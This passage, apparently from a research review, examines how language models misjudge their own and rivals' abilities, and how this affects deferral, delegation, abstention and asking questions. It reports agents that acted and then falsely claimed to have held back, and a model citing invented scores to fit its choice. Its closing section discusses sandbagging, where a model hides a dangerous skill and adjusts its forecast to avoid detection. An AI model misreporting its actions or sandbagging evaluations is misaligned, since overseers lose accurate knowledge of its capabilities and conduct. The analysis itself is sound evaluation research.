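Under the same formulas, if she learns that she scored 9, she no longer overestimates or underestimates her score, but her overplacement grows. With vE at 0, the weight for other people rises only to 4/5, so she expects them to have scored 8.2 and believes she is 0.8 points ahead, up from 0.5.

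### What experiments with people found

Moore and Healy's quiz experiment, described at the start, produced all four errors. Between the hard and easy quizzes, average scores rose by 8.15 questions and participants' estimates of their own scores rose by 7.14, or 0.88 per extra correct answer. Their estimates of other participants' scores rose by only about 0.65 per extra correct answer, assuming those participants scored about the same on average. As the model predicts, estimates of others' scores rose less than estimates of their own, which rose less than actual scores.

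Moore and Healy also measured how much people's estimates after the quiz depended on what they had expected before it. Prior expectations had a weight of 0.08 when people estimated their own scores and 0.28 when they estimated someone else's. The errors did not steadily shrink over the eighteen quizzes, although participants received full feedback after each one. People who gave wider ranges for their own scores made larger errors, underestimating more on easy quizzes and overestimating more on hard ones.

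Participants expected to score 5.36 before seeing a quiz, so their errors should have changed sign at about that score, but they changed sign closer to 7. Moore and Healy suggest that people have better information about how they did on easy quizzes. For example, someone who names the capital of the United States knows that the answer is right, while someone guessing at the best-selling album of all time may have little idea whether the guess is right.

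*Overconfidence in absolute and relative performance* (Grieco and Hogarth, 2008) tested the theory in four experiments and confirmed only the half about estimation. In total, 226 participants took a 20-question quiz with either two answer options per question (easy) or five (hard). On average, every group with the hard version overestimated its score, by 1.8 to 4.3 questions, and every group with the easy version underestimated it, by 1.4 to 2.5.

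Participants made six choices between two gambles, which measured placement. One gamble had a 50% chance of winning, and the other had a chance equal to the participant's percentile in the group, so people who thought they had beaten most of the others should have preferred the second. In the first experiment, people with the hard quiz bet on their own rank an average of 3.16 times out of six, and people with the easy quiz 2.63 times. Neither figure differed significantly from 3, and across all four experiments difficulty had no detectable effect on these bets.

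This is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems. In the first experiment, actual scores averaged 8.36 on the hard quiz and 13.52 on the easy one, but people's estimates of their own scores barely differed, averaging 10.76 and 11.67. According to the theory, their estimates of other people's scores should have differed even less. The two groups' placement errors could then have differed by at most 0.91 questions out of 20, a difference that could easily go undetected with only a few gambles.

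Grieco and Hogarth then told participants their own scores and offered the gambles again. Bets on their own rank fell from 3.16 to 1.72 in the hard group and rose from 2.63 to 3.78 in the easy group. An appendix implies smaller changes, to about 2.6 and 3.2, but the pattern was similar in their third experiment. The model predicts this pattern, because learning one's own score should increase the placement error.

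The question format also mattered. In the fourth experiment, participants ranked four options instead of choosing between two, and they avoided betting on themselves whether the quiz was hard or easy. Yet 73% said they were about as good as the others. Bets may also reflect a dislike of unknown odds, so a test of placement in language models would need to ask for expected scores directly.

### Easy and hard question sets

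The most thorough test of the estimation half in language models is Michael and colleagues' study of eleven models. They preregistered the study, committing to an analysis plan in advance, but the plan did not include comparing easy and hard question sets. The table averages their published results across all eleven models on four of the sets.

| Question set | Correct answers | Stated confidence | Gap |
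|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 96% | 91% | −5 points |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94% | 82% | −12 points |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82% | 92% | +10 points |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 59% | 84% | +25 points |

The models were underconfident on the two easy sets and overconfident on the two harder ones, except for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, which was overconfident on all four. But part of the difference in confidence may come from the type of task rather than difficulty, because the reading questions come with a passage and the trivia questions don't.

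The logic puzzles also show that difficulty depends on the model. Four models got 95% to 97% of them right, while the other seven got between 29% and 45%. Average confidence was about 94% in the first group and 78% in the second. The groups therefore differed by 59 points in accuracy but only 16 points in confidence.

### LifeEval

Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval, the test of lifespan guesses described earlier, to vary difficulty without changing the type of question. A guess counts as right if it falls within a margin of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The life tables give the probability that the best possible guess is right, and the researchers define difficulty as 1 minus this probability. For example, if the best possible guess has a 20% chance of being right, the question has a difficulty of 0.8.

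On the hardest questions, with a margin of one year, the models averaged 34.2% confidence, but their guesses had only a 9.6% chance of being right. On the easiest, with a margin of 20 years, they averaged 80.5% confidence when the chance was 92.0%. Their confidence rose as the questions got easier, but only a little over half as much as their chance of being right.

For each model, the researchers calculated a coefficient for how quickly overconfidence rises with difficulty. It is 0 if overconfidence doesn't rise and 1 if confidence stays about the same while the chance of success falls. The average was 0.168 for the five reasoning models and 0.732 for the six chat models. When the best possible chance of success falls by 10 percentage points, a typical chat model therefore lowers its confidence by less than 3 points and a typical reasoning model by more than 8.

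Some models may have memorized the life tables. To test for this, Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the models' written reasoning for signs that they had memorized specific values. The table shows the coefficients for all answers and for those with no such signs, with the number of remaining answers in brackets. The last column gives the share of confidence figures that were multiples of 5%.

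| Model | Type | Coefficient, all answers | Coefficient, no signs of memory | Multiples of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.05 | 0.05 (45) | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 0.09 | 0.08 (35) | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 0.18 | 0.18 (692) | 90% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 0.19 | 0.41 (36) | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 0.33 | 0.26 (483) | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 0.19 | 0.24 (261) | 49% |
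| GPT-4o | Chat | 0.60 | 0.60 (706) | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 0.78 | 0.77 (709) | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 0.87 | 0.88 (238) | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 0.94 | 0.90 (252) | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 1.00 | 0.99 (731) | 100% |

The averages hardly change, at 0.197 for reasoning models and 0.728 for chat models. But DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 each have fewer than 50 answers left, so nearly all the remaining evidence for reasoning models comes from two versions of Claude Sonnet. Those two still did far better than most chat models, though Gemini 2.5 Flash is an exception. It was also the only chat model to match the best reasoning models on the logic puzzles, so the label "chat" may not describe it well.

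Rounding does not cause the effect. Rounding to the nearest 5% changes an answer by at most 2.5 points, and the average error on the hardest questions was almost 25. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rounded 90% of its answers and still had a low coefficient. But the models with the highest coefficients rounded almost all their answers, which is consistent with the tendency to reuse a few familiar numbers.

Seven of the eleven coefficients for all answers fall within the range found in people, although the comparison is rough because people estimated whole scores. The same calculation gives about 0.12 for Moore and Healy's participants and between 0.59 and 0.93 for the groups in Grieco and Hogarth's experiments, so there is no single human level of the hard-easy effect.

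A LifeEval question with a one-year margin is hard because nobody can predict a death that closely, and more skill would help little. The result is strong evidence that stated confidence responds too little to difficulty, but a model might respond differently to a difficult proof or programming task.

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* reports a similar pattern in programming. It used the popularity of programming languages as a measure of difficulty, since models have seen less code in rare languages. Models were more overconfident in rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog, and close to calibrated or underconfident in Python and JavaScript. The correlations with three popularity rankings ranged from 0.68 to 0.80, but the exact figures are hard to interpret because the paper's table labels the measured quantity as perceived performance, while its text describes it as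 overconfidence.

### Estimates without answers

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* tested whether models adjust their confidence to difficulty better when they estimate their scores without answering the questions. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B were tested on physics, chemistry and biology questions at high school, college and expert level. In the standard method, a model answered each question and gave its confidence in the same reply. The alternative method used the separate prompt described earlier, which asks only how many questions out of ten the model expects to get right.

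The table gives the average ECE over the nine combinations of subject and level, in percentage points.

| Model | Confidence given with the answer | Estimate without answering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 13.2 | 43% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 13.8 | 58% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 14.5 | 46% |

The paper attributes the 58% reduction to GPT-4o, but its column of averages swaps the figures for GPT-4o and Claude. The averages above come from the individual results.

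Most of the improvement was on hard questions. On expert chemistry, for example, Claude's ECE fell from 51.8 to 21.7. On college biology, where Claude got almost 90% of the questions right, its ECE rose from 4.2 to 17.1, and Llama's rose from 1.4 to 17.1. The researchers acknowledge that their method can cause underconfidence on easy tasks.

For Claude and Llama, the separate prompt seems mainly to have lowered the estimates. Both models' estimates stayed relatively flat as accuracy changed, while GPT-4o's became more sensitive to difficulty. Lower estimates can produce a hard-easy effect even if the model learns nothing about difficulty. A model that always expects to score 95% will overestimate itself on almost every test. If it always expects 60%, it will overestimate itself on hard tests and underestimate itself on easy ones. How much a model's estimates change with accuracy is therefore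 more informative than whether it makes both kinds of error.

GPT-4o's standard confidence could even rise when questions got harder. It averaged 77% confidence on 100 questions from NaturalQuestions-open and got 74% right, but averaged 87% confidence on 100 questions from the harder SimpleQA and got 31% right. When it estimated its confidence without answering, it averaged 25% on SimpleQA, compared with 36% accuracy, which would be underestimation on a hard test. But the paper reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 6 points for that result, and ECE can't be smaller than the 11-point gap between the averages, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

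### Whether the effect is a statistical artefact

Some psychologists think random error produces the hard-easy effect, and Michael and colleagues themselves call this the most parsimonious explanation. The objection covers several problems, which don't all apply to the same results.

The most serious problem is using the same answers to measure both difficulty and overconfidence. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly and accurately reports that chance every time. If a researcher labels the questions it got wrong "hard" and the ones it got right "easy", the model will look overconfident by 70 points on the hard questions and underconfident by 30 on the easy ones. Averaging over a whole test reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it. On tests of ten such questions, the model will sometimes score 5 and sometimes 9 by chance, so an estimate of 7 will look too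 high on some tests and too low on others.

Researchers can avoid this by measuring difficulty separately from the answers they score. LifeEval does this with life tables. On ordinary questions, a tester could run the model 20 times, use ten runs to sort the questions by difficulty and calculate the model's errors from the other ten. Other systems' scores are also independent of the scored answers, but they measure how hard a question is for those systems, not for the model being tested. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence from a problem's difficulty for a reference population. A model may find a problem easy that most others find hard, so high confidence on it need not be a mistake.

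A model might also have a sound estimate of its confidence but state it with a random error. With independent difficulty levels, these errors should largely cancel out when the tester averages many answers. They can't cancel completely near 0% or 100%, because reports can't go past those limits. But this effect is too small to explain the LifeEval result. Even if the errors had a standard deviation of 50 points, limiting reports to between 0% and 100% would raise a true average of 9.6% only to about 24%, well short of the 34.2% that the models reported.

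Independent measurement doesn't answer one version of the objection. Suppose half the questions in a set have a 90% chance of success and half have a 50% chance, and a model that can't tell them apart gives all of them 70%. It is perfectly calibrated, because it is right on 70% of the questions to which it gives 70%. Yet it overestimates itself by 20 points on the hard questions and underestimates itself by 20 on the easy ones. Moore and Healy's model describes the same situation. The errors are real and will affect an operator who gives the AI model only hard tasks, but the AI model may be making the best use of limited information.

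That defence doesn't work for LifeEval, because the question states the margin of error. A model needs no hidden information to infer that a guess is less likely to be within 1 year of the truth than within 20. Claude Haiku 3, with a coefficient of almost exactly 1, made almost no use of the stated margin, while the reasoning models made better use of it.

On ordinary tasks, models probably lack some information about difficulty and also leave some of what they have out of their stated confidence. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking a graduate economics exam, found that they could identify the hardest tasks as hard. Below that level, their difficulty ratings barely tracked their success. A single coefficient would hide this difference because it represents sensitivity as constant across difficulty levels.

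Bhattacharyya and colleagues studied twelve models, dividing the tasks into standard and hard groups. They tested how much adding other ratings to a model's confidence improved predictions of its failures. For the proprietary models, the other ratings added little on standard tasks but substantially more on hard ones, which suggests that confidence left out some information about likely failure. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rating of its own ability was especially useful on the hard tasks.

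### The untested half of the pattern

These results all concern estimation, though those based on single answers mix it with overprecision. None compares the score a model expects for itself with the scores it expects for other systems. The personas in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* don't provide this comparison, because no real experts or laymen took the tests. Testers could make it by running the whole-test protocol described earlier on both easy and hard tests.

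Moore and Healy's prediction for placement depends on people knowing more about themselves than about others, which may not hold for language models. Their formulas give different predictions for the opposite case, but no experiment has tested these on language models. Suppose a model has a noisy impression of one rival's score and no direct information about its own. The two weights then swap, so with the same variances as before, the impression gets a weight of 5/8 in the model's estimate of the rival's score and 4/8 in its estimate of its own.

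| Both systems' score | Estimate of own score | Estimate of rival's score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (easy test) | 7 | 7.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 1 (hard test) | 3 | 2.5 | +2 | +0.5 |

The estimation errors keep the same direction, but the placement errors reverse. On a hard test, such a model would overestimate its own score and also rank itself ahead of its rival. When people decide whether someone else would do better on a hard test, their underplacement counteracts their overestimation, but this model's overplacement would not.

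The reversal depends on what information the model has. If it has equally good information about itself and its rival, the two estimates will regress by the same amount and difficulty will have no average effect on placement. The same is true if it has information only about how an average system performed, since it would then have no basis for estimating a different score for itself. A model might also have a rival's results on an old public benchmark but no information about either system on a new private test. Its placement errors could then differ between the two tests even if both were equally hard.

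## What each error does to deferral decisions

Whether a model should attempt a task depends on its chance of success and on what success and failure are worth. Overestimation makes it attempt tasks it should decline, and a placement error makes it give a task to the wrong system. Overprecision often does no harm, but it can stop a model from checking before it commits.

### The threshold for attempting a task

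Suppose success earns a reward *r*, failure costs *c*, and declining earns nothing. If the chance of success is *p*, an attempt earns *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *c* on average. This is more than zero when

**p > c ÷ (r + c)**

If failure does as much harm as success does good, the model should attempt any task it has more than a 50% chance of completing. If the harm is four times the benefit, the threshold rises to 80%.

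Suppose a model estimates its chance of success at 85% when the true figure is 65%. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure a penalty of 4, the model's estimate gives an expected result of 0.85 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25, so it attempts the task instead of deferring. The true expected result is 0.65 − 0.35 × 4 = −0.75. The table shows the same 20-percentage-point overestimate at three different penalties.

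| Cost of failure | Threshold | Model's choice | Right choice | Expected result of the model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Attempt | Attempt | +0.30 |
| 4 | 80% | Attempt | Decline | −0.75 |
| 9 | 90% | Decline | Decline | 0 |

The error changes the decision only if the threshold falls between the true chance and the stated one, which here means a cost between about 1.9 and 5.7. An overestimate that was harmless in testing can therefore become harmful when the model is used for work with different stakes.

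Underestimation makes a model decline tasks worth attempting. If a success gains 1 point and a failure loses 4, a model that estimated its chance of success at 65% when the true chance was 85% would decline the task and give up an expected gain of 0.25 points. Operators are less likely to notice this error, because a declined task leaves no record of whether the model would have succeeded.

### Passing a task to another system

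If the reward for success (*r*) and the cost of failure (*c*) are the same whichever system does the task, keeping it rather than passing it on changes the expected result by (*r* + *c*) × (own chance of success − other system's chance). The decision depends only on the gap between the two estimates, so it is a question of placement. If handing over the task carries a fee *h*, it is worthwhile only when the other system's chance of success is higher by more than *h* ÷ (*r* + *c*).

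Suppose a model has a 65% chance of success and its teammate has 70%, but the model overestimates both by 20 percentage points. It compares 85% with 90% and correctly picks the teammate. If success scores 1 and failure scores −4, the teammate's expected score is 0.50 by the model's estimates but actually −0.50. The model's own expected score is even lower, so neither should attempt the task.

A model can also estimate its own ability accurately and still make the wrong deferral decision. If it correctly estimates its own chance of success at 65% but estimates its teammate's at 60% when it is really 75%, it will keep the task. If a success gains one point and a failure loses one, the model will average 0.30 points by keeping the task instead of the 0.50 it would get by deferring.

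*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tests how well models judge a partner from its record. In one scenario, a model sees its partner succeed or fail at one job, then decides whether to delegate an unrelated job to it. The first result should not affect the decision, because the partner's chance of success at the second job stays at 73.5% and delegating has a lower expected cost than using a backup (3.18 against 3.5). Across the main scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol made the wrong decision in 10 of 972 cases, GPT-6 Luna in 88 of 972 and Claude Sonnet 5 in 144 of 970. Some recent models can therefore use evidence about a partner very well when they have it.

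### When overprecision costs something

Suppose success earns 1, failure loses 1, and a model's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 30% to 90%. The average is 60%, so an attempt is worth 0.20. A model that is certain its chance is exactly 60% calculates the same value and makes the same choice, so overprecision does no harm in a single decision with fixed payoffs.

That changes if the model can first find out its true chance, for example by trying a small part of the task. It would then go ahead only if the chance was above 50%, which happens two times in three. In those cases the chance averages 70% and the attempt is worth 0.40, so the expected result is ⅔ × 0.40, or about 0.27. This is about 0.07 more than the model would expect from attempting the task without the test. A model that is certain its chance is 60% sees no benefit in the test and will skip it even if it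 takes almost no effort. An underprecise model overvalues the test. If it thought its chance could be anywhere from 20% to 100%, it would expect the test to add 0.11.

Failures that share a cause create a similar problem. In the earlier example, every result depended on a software tool that works 70% of the time. If there are ten such tasks, and each success adds 1 point and each failure subtracts 1, attempting all ten scores 4 on average. A model that accounts for the shared cause will stop after the first failure, which raises the average to 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 1 = 6.7. A model that treats the tasks as independent will treat the first failure as chance and continue.

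A limit on losses makes this error more serious. If the ten tasks were independent, the chance of losing more than 5 would be about 0.2%. Because they share a tool, the chance of losing 10 is 30%. A model that reported the 0.2% figure would badly mislead an operator who could not absorb a loss of 10.

### Contracts with a price for failure

Barkan and colleagues tested models' decisions by offering each model nine programming contracts in a row. Each contract was a BigCodeBench problem that paid $1 for correct code and charged $1 for incorrect code. For each one, the model stated its chance of success and either accepted, which meant writing the code, or declined. It then learned the result and its running profit, and the whole history stayed in the conversation. The researchers turned reasoning off, as in their short coding tasks.

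The researchers designed the experiment so that half the contracts were solvable. They started with 271 problems that every model in the original line-up had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They then built one sequence for each possible pattern of solvable and unsolvable contracts, or 2⁹ = 512 in total. GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later, so the researchers replaced the problems that did not fit those two models. On average, accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing, while a model with perfect self-knowledge would earn 50 cents per contract.

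The models lost much of this profit because they overestimated their chances of success. By the ninth contract, every model's average estimate was still above 50%, even though about half its attempts had failed. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its estimates, and its profit stayed near zero. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 learned much more from failure. Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to roughly 50% by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

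The models that improved did so mainly by becoming more selective, which let them use their existing ability to tell solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. That ability improved little. In this experiment, the average profit per contract, in dollars, is half the difference between the share of solvable contracts a model accepts and the share of unsolvable ones it accepts. A model that accepts everything therefore earns nothing, however well its estimates rank the contracts. If it instead accepts 65% of the solvable contracts and 35% of the unsolvable ones, it earns an average of 15 cents per contract.

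Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell much further than its stated estimates did. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion, meaning that the model would risk a dollar only at better than even odds. For each level of accumulated profit, they found the stated probability that best separated accepted from declined contracts. These cut-offs predicted nearly all decisions, and every model appeared risk-averse. The researchers conclude that the models chose approximately rationally given their estimates, and that the estimates were the problem.

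This conclusion is plausible, but the test was lenient. The researchers fitted the cut-offs to the same decisions they were explaining, and a low cut-off will fit any model that accepts almost everything. Each model also wrote its estimate on the same line, just before its decision, which may have made the two agree more.

A model may also be cautious because it has learned from its failures that when it states 80%, its real chance of success is closer to 50%. The prompt encouraged this discounting by telling models that a failed contract showed they had been overconfident. Such a model would decline the same contracts as a risk-averse model that took its own 80% at face value. An operator would want to know which explanation is right, because a risk-averse model would keep turning down good work even if its estimates became accurate.

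Overprecision might explain why some models learned so little. Imagine two models that both start out expecting a 90% success rate. One holds this belief as firmly as if it had seen ten earlier tasks, and the other as if it had seen a hundred. After four successes and four failures, the first model should lower its estimate to 72%, but the second only to 87%. The experiment did not collect ranges, so we can't tell whether GPT 4.1 was too certain of its success rate or failed to use the feedback.

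### Face value or recalibrated

In *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, the same researchers decided for the models which contracts to accept, to see how much of the lost profit came from overestimation. They compared two ways of setting the cut-off. The direct approach treats a model's estimates as accurate and applies the threshold rule, so with equal stakes it accepts every contract with a stated chance of success above 50%. The recalibrated approach uses the model's actual results to find the cut-off that would have earned the most.

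GPT-4.1 rated every problem above 50%, so under the direct approach it accepted every contract and earned nothing. With recalibration it earned about 10 cents per contract. With perfect self-knowledge it would have earned 50 cents, so overestimation accounted for about 10 cents of the shortfall and poor discrimination for the other 40. Llama 3 70B, the least capable model tested, earned the most under the direct approach because it was less overconfident than the others.

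Recalibration helped only when contracts were moderately difficult. The table shows why, using a hypothetical model that accepts 60% of solvable contracts and 40% of unsolvable ones.

| Share of contracts that are solvable | Average profit with this cut-off | Best result without any self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$0.20 | $0 (decline all) |
| 50% | +$0.10 | $0 (either) |
| 80% | +$0.40 | +$0.60 (accept all) |

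A different cut-off might do better on the harder set, but to make any profit a model would have to accept solvable contracts at more than four times the rate of unsolvable ones. None of the models distinguished the two well enough to benefit much at the extremes.

The direct approach describes an agent that acts alone on its own beliefs. The recalibrated approach suits an operator who has kept records of the model's performance. A model could also recalibrate itself, either from results in the conversation, as the Sonnet models partly did, or from training data that included research on overconfident models.

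Operators can also enforce the threshold with software. Wang and colleagues, whose models kept answering under heavy penalties, applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence after they had answered. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this greatly reduced all ten models' losses. GPT-5-nano's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.688 to −0.004, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from −0.517 to −0.169. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

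All ten scores were still negative, though, and a model that declined every question would have scored zero. Enforcing the rule corrected the models' failure to respond to the penalty, but the numbers it used were still too high.

### The Delegate Game

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) uses the Delegate Game, which, unlike the contract experiment, gives the model a teammate. The model never has to state its confidence. It first answers a set of questions on its own, which gives a baseline. In the game, it sees 50 earlier questions with feedback on which ones its teammate got right. It then answers or delegates each new question, aiming for the team to get as many right as possible.

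Wrong answers aren't penalized in this game, so the model should delegate whenever its teammate is more likely to be right. If the model overrates itself and its teammate by the same amount, its decisions don't change. Suppose the teammate gets 40% right, and the model has a 90% chance on half the questions and a 10% chance on the rest. If the model can tell which are which, it should answer the ones where it has a 90% chance and delegate the others. The team will then get 65% right, compared with 50% if the model answered everything itself.

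Ackerman tested 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025 on science questions and factual questions, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. The main measure was the correlation between whether a model chose to answer a question and whether it had answered that question correctly at baseline. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model chose to answer exactly the questions it had got right at baseline, and 0 would mean no relationship.

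A model could do fairly well at this by delegating questions that look hard, without knowing anything about itself. Ackerman therefore controlled for surface cues such as the topic, the type of answer, the length of the question and, for the science questions, how difficult people had rated them. For some models, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

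With surface cues controlled, the highest correlation for any model on any question set was 0.3. A model that could answer half the questions would have that correlation if it kept 65% of the questions it could answer and 35% of those it couldn't. Most of the recent models did better than chance on at least some question sets, but few did so on all four. Newer models tended to score higher.

Baseline correctness is an imperfect measure of what a model knows, because a lucky guess counts as knowledge. Models also gave a different answer in the game than at baseline on nearly 30% of the questions they kept. Ackerman's second measure was how widely a model spread its probability over the answer options at baseline. This spread correlated with delegation at up to nearly 0.5, which suggests that models have more information about their uncertainty than their right and wrong answers show.

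The models often relied on misleading cues instead. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with higher accuracy, so models were delegating questions they tended to get right. For example, several models delegated more when a factual question asked for a number, although they answered those more accurately than average.

Models also differed in how willing they were to delegate. In almost every test, OpenAI's models answered too many questions themselves, given their ability, and some models were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate that had got every earlier question right. Grok 3 delegated too much. It sometimes handed questions to a teammate that had answered only 5 out of 50 correctly, while mentioning what its own answer would have been. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the research, also lists Gemini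 2.0 Flash as delegating too much, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as delegating too little.

These tendencies probably have a cause other than placement errors, although they look like them. The same general pattern appeared in a version with no teammate, where models could pass on a question. Almost all models also delegated more when the teammate was better. Ackerman suggests that post-training gives some models a habit of answering and others a habit of deferring. Such a habit would distort decisions even if both estimates were correct.

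Some of the models' explanations support this. Ackerman gave Claude Opus 4.1 no feedback on its earlier answers, yet it claimed in one explanation that it had got 11 of the 50 right and in another that it had got 32 right. It seemed to choose whichever score suited the decision it was about to make.

Only Claude Sonnet 3.5's team scored higher than the better of its two players would have alone, and only on two of the four question sets, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points. In most other cases, giving every question to the stronger player would have worked better.

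Newer research again finds that models delegate too little. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) had models choose whether to solve or delegate each question before attempting it. Every model chose to solve more questions than it could answer correctly. The paper notes that a model could choose to solve the same number of questions as it can answer correctly and still show poor judgement, because it could choose the wrong ones.

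*Nudgeability* (2026) proposes isolating a model's habit of answering alone by offering it free help that is guaranteed to be correct, so the model never gains anything by refusing. The share of questions the model still answers by itself is its "residual self-reliance". The paper separately counts how many of these the model had failed without help, because only those refusals are likely to do damage.

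Agents can also hand over a task partway through. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) has a weaker model keep a running estimate of whether it will succeed, and pass the work to a stronger one when carrying on is no longer worthwhile. This could avoid a lot of wasted effort, but only if the estimates fall when a task is going badly. The Sonnet agents in Barkan and colleagues' long coding tasks became more confident even on the tasks they would fail, so a rule based on their raw estimates would become less likely to trigger a handover as the work went on.

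### Declining to answer or act

How often a model should decline to answer depends on the stakes, so a high rate of declining is not good or bad in itself. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared models' answers to questions with their later decisions about whether to abstain on the same questions. These are its results for SimpleQA's factual questions.

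| Model | Answers that were right | Abstained after a right answer | Abstained after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 65% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54% | 62% | 75% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58% | 14% | 17% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 7% | 13% |

All four models abstained only slightly more often on questions they had answered wrong. If a right answer gained one point and a wrong answer lost one, GPT-4o would score 0.27 points per question by answering everything but only 0.17 with its actual abstentions, so it would be too cautious. If a wrong answer lost four points, the same abstentions would be very useful, because GPT-4o would roughly break even instead of losing 0.82 points per question by answering everything.

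Some current models that know less than others score higher because they decline more questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual knowledge that adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives no points for a refusal. In early November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but a net score of only 46, which implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Its results imply that it answered about 59% correctly and fewer than 5% wrong. If each wrong answer subtracted four points instead of one, Carbon would score about 40 and Fable about −20.

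Agents that use tools have to decide whether to act as well as whether to answer. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this decision with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other task is the same except for a single change that makes going ahead a mistake, such as a missing detail, contradictory instructions or a broken tool. An agent passes a pair only if it completes the first task and holds back on the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

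The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but only 59.1% of those they should have declined. A model that solved one version of a task was no more likely to correctly decline the other.

In most of these failures, the reason to stop lies in the instructions or the environment, so they are not errors of self-estimation. The exception is the group of tasks in which the agent lacks the tools it needs. Agents passed 67% of pairs in this group, the easiest, compared with 28% for conflicting evidence. They may therefore notice a missing tool more readily than a flaw in the task itself.

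The stakes made little difference to whether the agents refused, as with Wang and colleagues' models. When they should have abstained, the agents refused 63% of tasks that would change something, such as by sending an email or deleting a file, and 62% of tasks that involved writing a report. In the worst failures, which occurred in 2.6% of the runs that called for abstaining, agents acted first and then claimed to have held back. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

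### Asking for missing information

Asking a question is often better than guessing or giving up. Overprecision should be harmful here, because a model that is certain of its interpretation has no reason to check it. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 software and database tasks and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five essential details in each. For instance, a task might be to count the "quick pit stops" in a set of races, with no definition of "quick". The agent usually discovers these gaps only after starting work, and it can ask a simulated colleague about them.

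With all the information supplied, the four models tested solved 75% to 89% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide what to ask, they solved 4% to 24%. The models went wrong in different ways. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps in the information. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59% of them, but only 36% of its questions were relevant. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on those tasks, asking about 61% of the gaps, and 54% of its questions were relevant, but it did much worse on the software tasks.

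These failures don't prove that the models misjudged their ability. A model might accurately estimate how often it can fix a fully described problem and still not notice that a description is incomplete. The benchmark also didn't collect such estimates, so it can't distinguish a model that overlooked a gap from one that saw it and was too sure of its guess.

Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model using a reward for finding gaps without asking irrelevant questions. The model learned to ask better questions and solved more tasks, and training on one kind of task also helped with the other.

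The strongest models have improved greatly since that paper appeared in April 2026. On the leaderboard of Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* in early December 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 9.67 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.33, while GPT-6 Astra scored 65.32, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.33 and Muse Wonder scored 79.67. Better coding alone can't explain gains of this size, because the tasks are almost impossible to solve without the missing details. The leaderboard does not label its score, but it probably counts solved tasks, in which case a model would lose no points for asking far too many questions before reaching the right answer.

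## What each error does to sandbagging detection

When a model scores poorly on a test of a dangerous skill, such as hacking, an evaluator has to work out whether it lacks the skill and knows it, lacks the skill but expected to do well, or is holding back. *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that sandbagging is hard to detect because it means performing below the model's real ability, which the evaluator may not know. The model's forecast of its own score could serve as an estimate of that ability. The table shows what the evaluator might see if the model makes a forecast and then scores 40%.

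| What is happening | Forecast | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the skill and knows it | 40% | 40% | None |
| The model lacks the skill but overestimates itself | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| The model hides the skill but forecasts honestly | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| The model hides the skill and adjusts its forecast to match | 40% | 40% | None |

A large gap between a model's forecast and its score could mean that the model misjudged its ability or that it hid a skill. The absence of a gap doesn't rule out hiding, because a model that deliberately scores low also has a reason to misreport its forecast. An honest forecast of 80% would reveal the skill. Forecasts are therefore most useful if the model doesn't connect them with the test.

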